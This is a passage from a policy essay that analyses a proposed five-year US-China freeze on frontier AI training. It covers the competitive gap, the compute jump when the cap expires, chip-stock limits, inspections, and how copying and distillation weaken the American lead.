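When both countries improve at the same speed (*s* = 1), the gap stays at seven months. By the end of the freeze, it grows to 13 months if China is 10 percent slower and shrinks to one month if China is 10 percent faster. China would catch up by the last day if it were about 12 percent faster. This calculation assumes the whole lead comes from better methods, although part of it comes from larger training runs, so it probably understates how well China would do.

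Nobody knows what *s* would be. Copying a method is usually easier than inventing it, which favours China. But Parrack argued that more chips mean more experiments and more AI systems working as researchers, which favours the United States and will matter more as AI gets better at research.

If both countries' stocks of computing power grew equally fast and each country used the same share, the United States could put nine times as much computing power into a training run as China when the cap lapsed. The practical advantage might be less than ninefold. The United States already has nine times China's computing power but is only seven months ahead, partly because rival companies divide that power between them. Still, China might do fairly well under the cap and then fall behind when it ended.

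A limit on chips as well as training would help the United States if it held each country to its present stock, leaving China with about 11 percent of the American total for five years. A common ceiling at the American level would help China, which could build up to it while the United States stood still. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes something closer to the first arrangement, in which the United States would use export limits to keep a fixed advantage in computing power. Washington could do this without a treaty. Japan's navy resented the 60 percent ratio it accepted in the Washington Naval Treaty, and China is unlikely to sign a treaty that made a much lower ratio official.

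A complete halt would also restrict research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* argues that a durable halt has to cover computing power, algorithms and data, because progress in one could undo the limits on another. If this worked perfectly, neither country's AI would improve, and China would reach the level the United States had at the start only after 67 months. Scher and colleagues' draft would let developers keep running existing models, so American companies might have models that Chinese companies were not allowed to match. The halt could instead begin after China had caught up, but the United States would then give up its lead before the agreement restrained anyone.

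| What the freeze limits | Gap in models after five years | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs only | 1 to 13 months, if China's methods improve 10 percent faster or slower | Possibly China during the freeze; the United States when it ends |
| Training runs, with chip stocks at their present sizes | Probably seven months or more, because China has fewer chips for experiments | The United States |
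| Training runs, with one chip ceiling for both | Probably narrower | China |
| Training runs, chips and research | About seven months, unless China copies American models | The United States, or whichever country does secret research |

The last row depends heavily on inspection. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 possible ways to check limits on research, but a small team testing new ideas is much easier to hide than a large data centre.

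### A hundredfold jump

If quarterly chip sales kept doubling every nine months, they would be about 100 times larger after five years (2^(60/9) ≈ 102), and the stock of chips would grow by about the same factor. This is an illustration, not a forecast. Sales might grow more slowly if nobody could train larger models or if electricity ran short. But companies also buy chips to serve customers, and a cap on training alone would leave that demand in place.

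A developer could then train a model with 100 times as much computing power as soon as the cap lapsed. Without a freeze, developers would have reached the same scale gradually, and researchers could have studied many models along the way. Five years of better methods would add a 243-fold gain, so matching the first unrestricted run with today's methods would take about 25,000 times the computing power of the largest run allowed today. The gain from methods would have built up over the five years, so only the hundredfold increase in computing power would arrive at once.

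The table shows how other rules would change the jump, assuming a developer always uses the same share of the available chips for its largest run.

| Rule | Immediate rise in the largest run at year five | When runs reach 100 times the original cap |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap on training, no limit on chips | 100-fold | At once |
| Cap doubles on each of the first four anniversaries, then lapses | 6-fold | At once |
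| Cap stays for five years, then triples every six months | 3-fold | About two years later |
| Chip stocks stay fixed and chip factories do not grow | None | About five years later |
| Chip stocks stay fixed but chip factories keep growing | None | A little over a year later |

The limit on chip stocks prevents the sudden jump, but its effect afterwards depends on how much the factories expand during the freeze. In the last row, manufacturers expand as fast as they would without a freeze, perhaps making other kinds of chips in the meantime. They could then produce 100 times today's quarterly sales as soon as the limit ended. If past growth was also one doubling every nine months, today's stock equals about five quarters of sales at the current rate, so the enlarged factories would need about five quarters to make 100 times that stock.

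### When preparation would begin

Finke cites a record of four months for building a frontier data centre. A company that could match it could start four months before the end of a five-year freeze and be ready on the day the freeze ended. Most companies would probably allow more time. If a site with a new power supply takes two years, work would start at the end of year three. If a chip factory takes three years, its builder would commit to it at the end of year two.

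A limit on chip stocks would not prevent this. Companies could put up buildings, install cooling and connect power lines without owning any extra chips. They would be acting legally, like the Japanese designers who planned *Yamato* while the naval limits were in force. Other countries would see large empty data centres going up and have to decide whether to build their own.

If the freeze limited only training, the preparation would be even harder to recognise, because a data centre that serves customers can also train a model. Ordinary business growth would give a company the chips it needed for year six, without any secret plan. It would also be hard to accuse a rival of racing if its new data centres were busy serving paying customers.

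### Why the leading state may fear the date more

American officials have mostly argued that the United States cannot slow down at all. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said in September that the country "can't pause" because China would not. Qi cited a similar argument from Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, that the country would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium. Anthropic has argued that the democracies' main task is not to squander their advantage or make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

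On this view, the United States would have to compete again on the fixed end date, with a smaller lead. If China's methods improved 10 percent faster, the American lead would fall from seven months to four after two and a half years. Four months is also the notice period Finke proposed for leaving a freeze. An American government that waited longer than two and a half years to withdraw would have a lead shorter than the notice period, so it might leave early or refuse to sign.

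The concessions needed to get China to sign could make this worse. China would probably ask for looser export controls, and Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million of Nvidia's H200 chips, according to AI Frontiers. Chips that had already arrived would stay in China if the agreement collapsed. Critics of the Iran deal made the same complaint about early sanctions relief.

Parrack argues that the United States has less to fear from slowing research if its main advantage is nine times as much computing power, rather than a few months of research. It need not lose its lead, because it could use its chips to run more AI workers across the economy and, if necessary, in the armed forces. The argument would be weaker if export controls failed, or if China pooled its chips in one project while American companies kept competing with each other.

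Which side fears the end date more therefore depends on how the freeze treats chips. If the freeze limits only training, China has more reason to worry about year six, because the United States would have far more chips ready by then. If both countries can build up to the same number of chips, the United States has more reason to worry. The two governments may also disagree about how fast China's methods would improve. Each might sign because it expected to do better than the other, and the one that turned out to be wrong would then want to leave, as in Bowen and colleagues' model of risky agreements.

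### Ways to limit a pre-expiry build-up

Raising the cap in steps reduces the jump at expiry but gives up some of the delay. A cap that doubled on each of the first four anniversaries would allow runs 16 times larger in the fifth year than in the first. Starting the steps after year five would preserve the whole freeze, but the agreement would last about seven years, and a country that wanted the limits to end would have to accept the two extra years from the start. Automatic steps would take effect whether or not AI had become safer, but if both governments had to approve each step, either could block it.

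Short renewable terms would let a government leave before its position had deteriorated much. Chip sales would grow about 2.5-fold in one year, so a training cap that lapsed after a single term would be followed by a fairly small jump. But if the parties renewed it four times without limiting chips, they would face a hundredfold jump when it lapsed. Each term would also bring a new decision about whether to prepare for the cap to lapse. If a term lasted one year and a data centre took four months to build, a company would have to decide by month eight, perhaps before it knew whether the governments would renew.

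A limit on stockpiles would address the build-up most directly. To work, it would probably have to cover chip factories too, or at least how much they could deliver in the first months after expiry. Inspectors could monitor new AI chips in storage, as the Iran deal required for advanced centrifuges. The limit would be a heavy burden, since companies need chips for medicine, science and ordinary business as well as for training larger models. The parties would also have to choose between preserving the nine-to-one ratio, which China would resent, and letting China catch up.

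Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed a limit that lets companies keep their chips. Each company would disclose how it used its computing power, an independent auditor would check the disclosure, and no more than 15 percent could go to research on making AI more capable. They roughly estimated that the limit, if it began in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration driven by AI improving itself, by a year. But the limit would be easy to reverse. The company in their example disclosure uses 64 percent of its computing power for such research, so it could go from 15 back to 64 percent without buying any chips. Larsen and Dean think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use it to put a more durable agreement in place.

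Inspections could continue after the limits ended, so each country would learn about a large training run before it was finished. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes putting American and Chinese inspectors inside AI companies, where they could read messages, work logs and code and see how the companies used their chips. It argues that governments could do this without waiting for better technology. The technical alternatives still need work. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026), indirect checks on training are hard to protect against cheating, especially as algorithms improve and developers learn to spread one run over many sites.

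Human inspectors would create a different problem, because they would have to learn a good deal about a company's methods to check whether it was obeying limits on research. American companies have more methods worth learning, and an inspector who remembered one important idea could shorten their lead by months. The United States might accept losing part of its lead in exchange for a reliable warning of Chinese work. Inspections without an end date could also fail in practice, as they did in Iran after the attacks of June 2025.

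The parties could negotiate a successor before companies began preparing for the cap to expire. If large projects take two years, the talks would have to finish by the end of year three. Finke's plan gives the parties until the end of year five to agree on conditions, by which time companies might have spent two years and a great deal of money on preparation. An earlier deadline would help, as would a rule keeping the cap in force while talks continued. But that rule would let a government prolong the freeze by refusing to finish the talks, which is what a trailing state would fear most.

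A limit on chips combined with gradual increases in the training cap seems the most useful of these remedies, because it reduces the jump even if the successor talks fail. A ceiling that let China add chips slowly while the American stock stayed level would also offer China more than an end date does, because its position would improve during the freeze. Such a ceiling would be hard to get through Congress.

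### Speed, private companies and copying

AI is advancing much faster than the weapons covered by the earlier agreements did. In 1972 American officials could predict roughly how many missile submarines each side could build in five years. GPT-4 was OpenAI's best model less than four years ago. A five-year term is more than eight times as long as the present American lead, so neither government can have much idea what it would be free to build, or who would be ahead, when the term expired.

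Private companies would do most of the preparation. Governments ordered the battleships of 1937 and could have chosen not to, whereas AI companies buy chips because customers pay for the services that run on them. Their investors would expect them to use those chips fully once the law allowed it. Leicht warned that if even one major developer defects, the world faces almost as much risk as it would without a slowdown, so nearly all the leading companies would need to take part. Governments would have to bind the companies by law during the freeze and decide well before it ended which of those laws to keep.

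The ability to copy software probably matters most for an end date. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reported that China's growing use of distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, could undercut the American limits on chips. A thief who copied a model's files could have its full abilities almost at once, while a country that steals a centrifuge design still has to build thousands of centrifuges. Copying makes being second less of a disadvantage for China and makes the American lead harder to protect in a freeze.

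A lapse between two agreements would also be more dangerous for AI than for nuclear arms. The 14-month gap between START I and New START did little harm, but 14 months is twice the present American lead in AI. If a company trained a much more capable model in that time and released it for anyone to download, no later agreement could undo the release.
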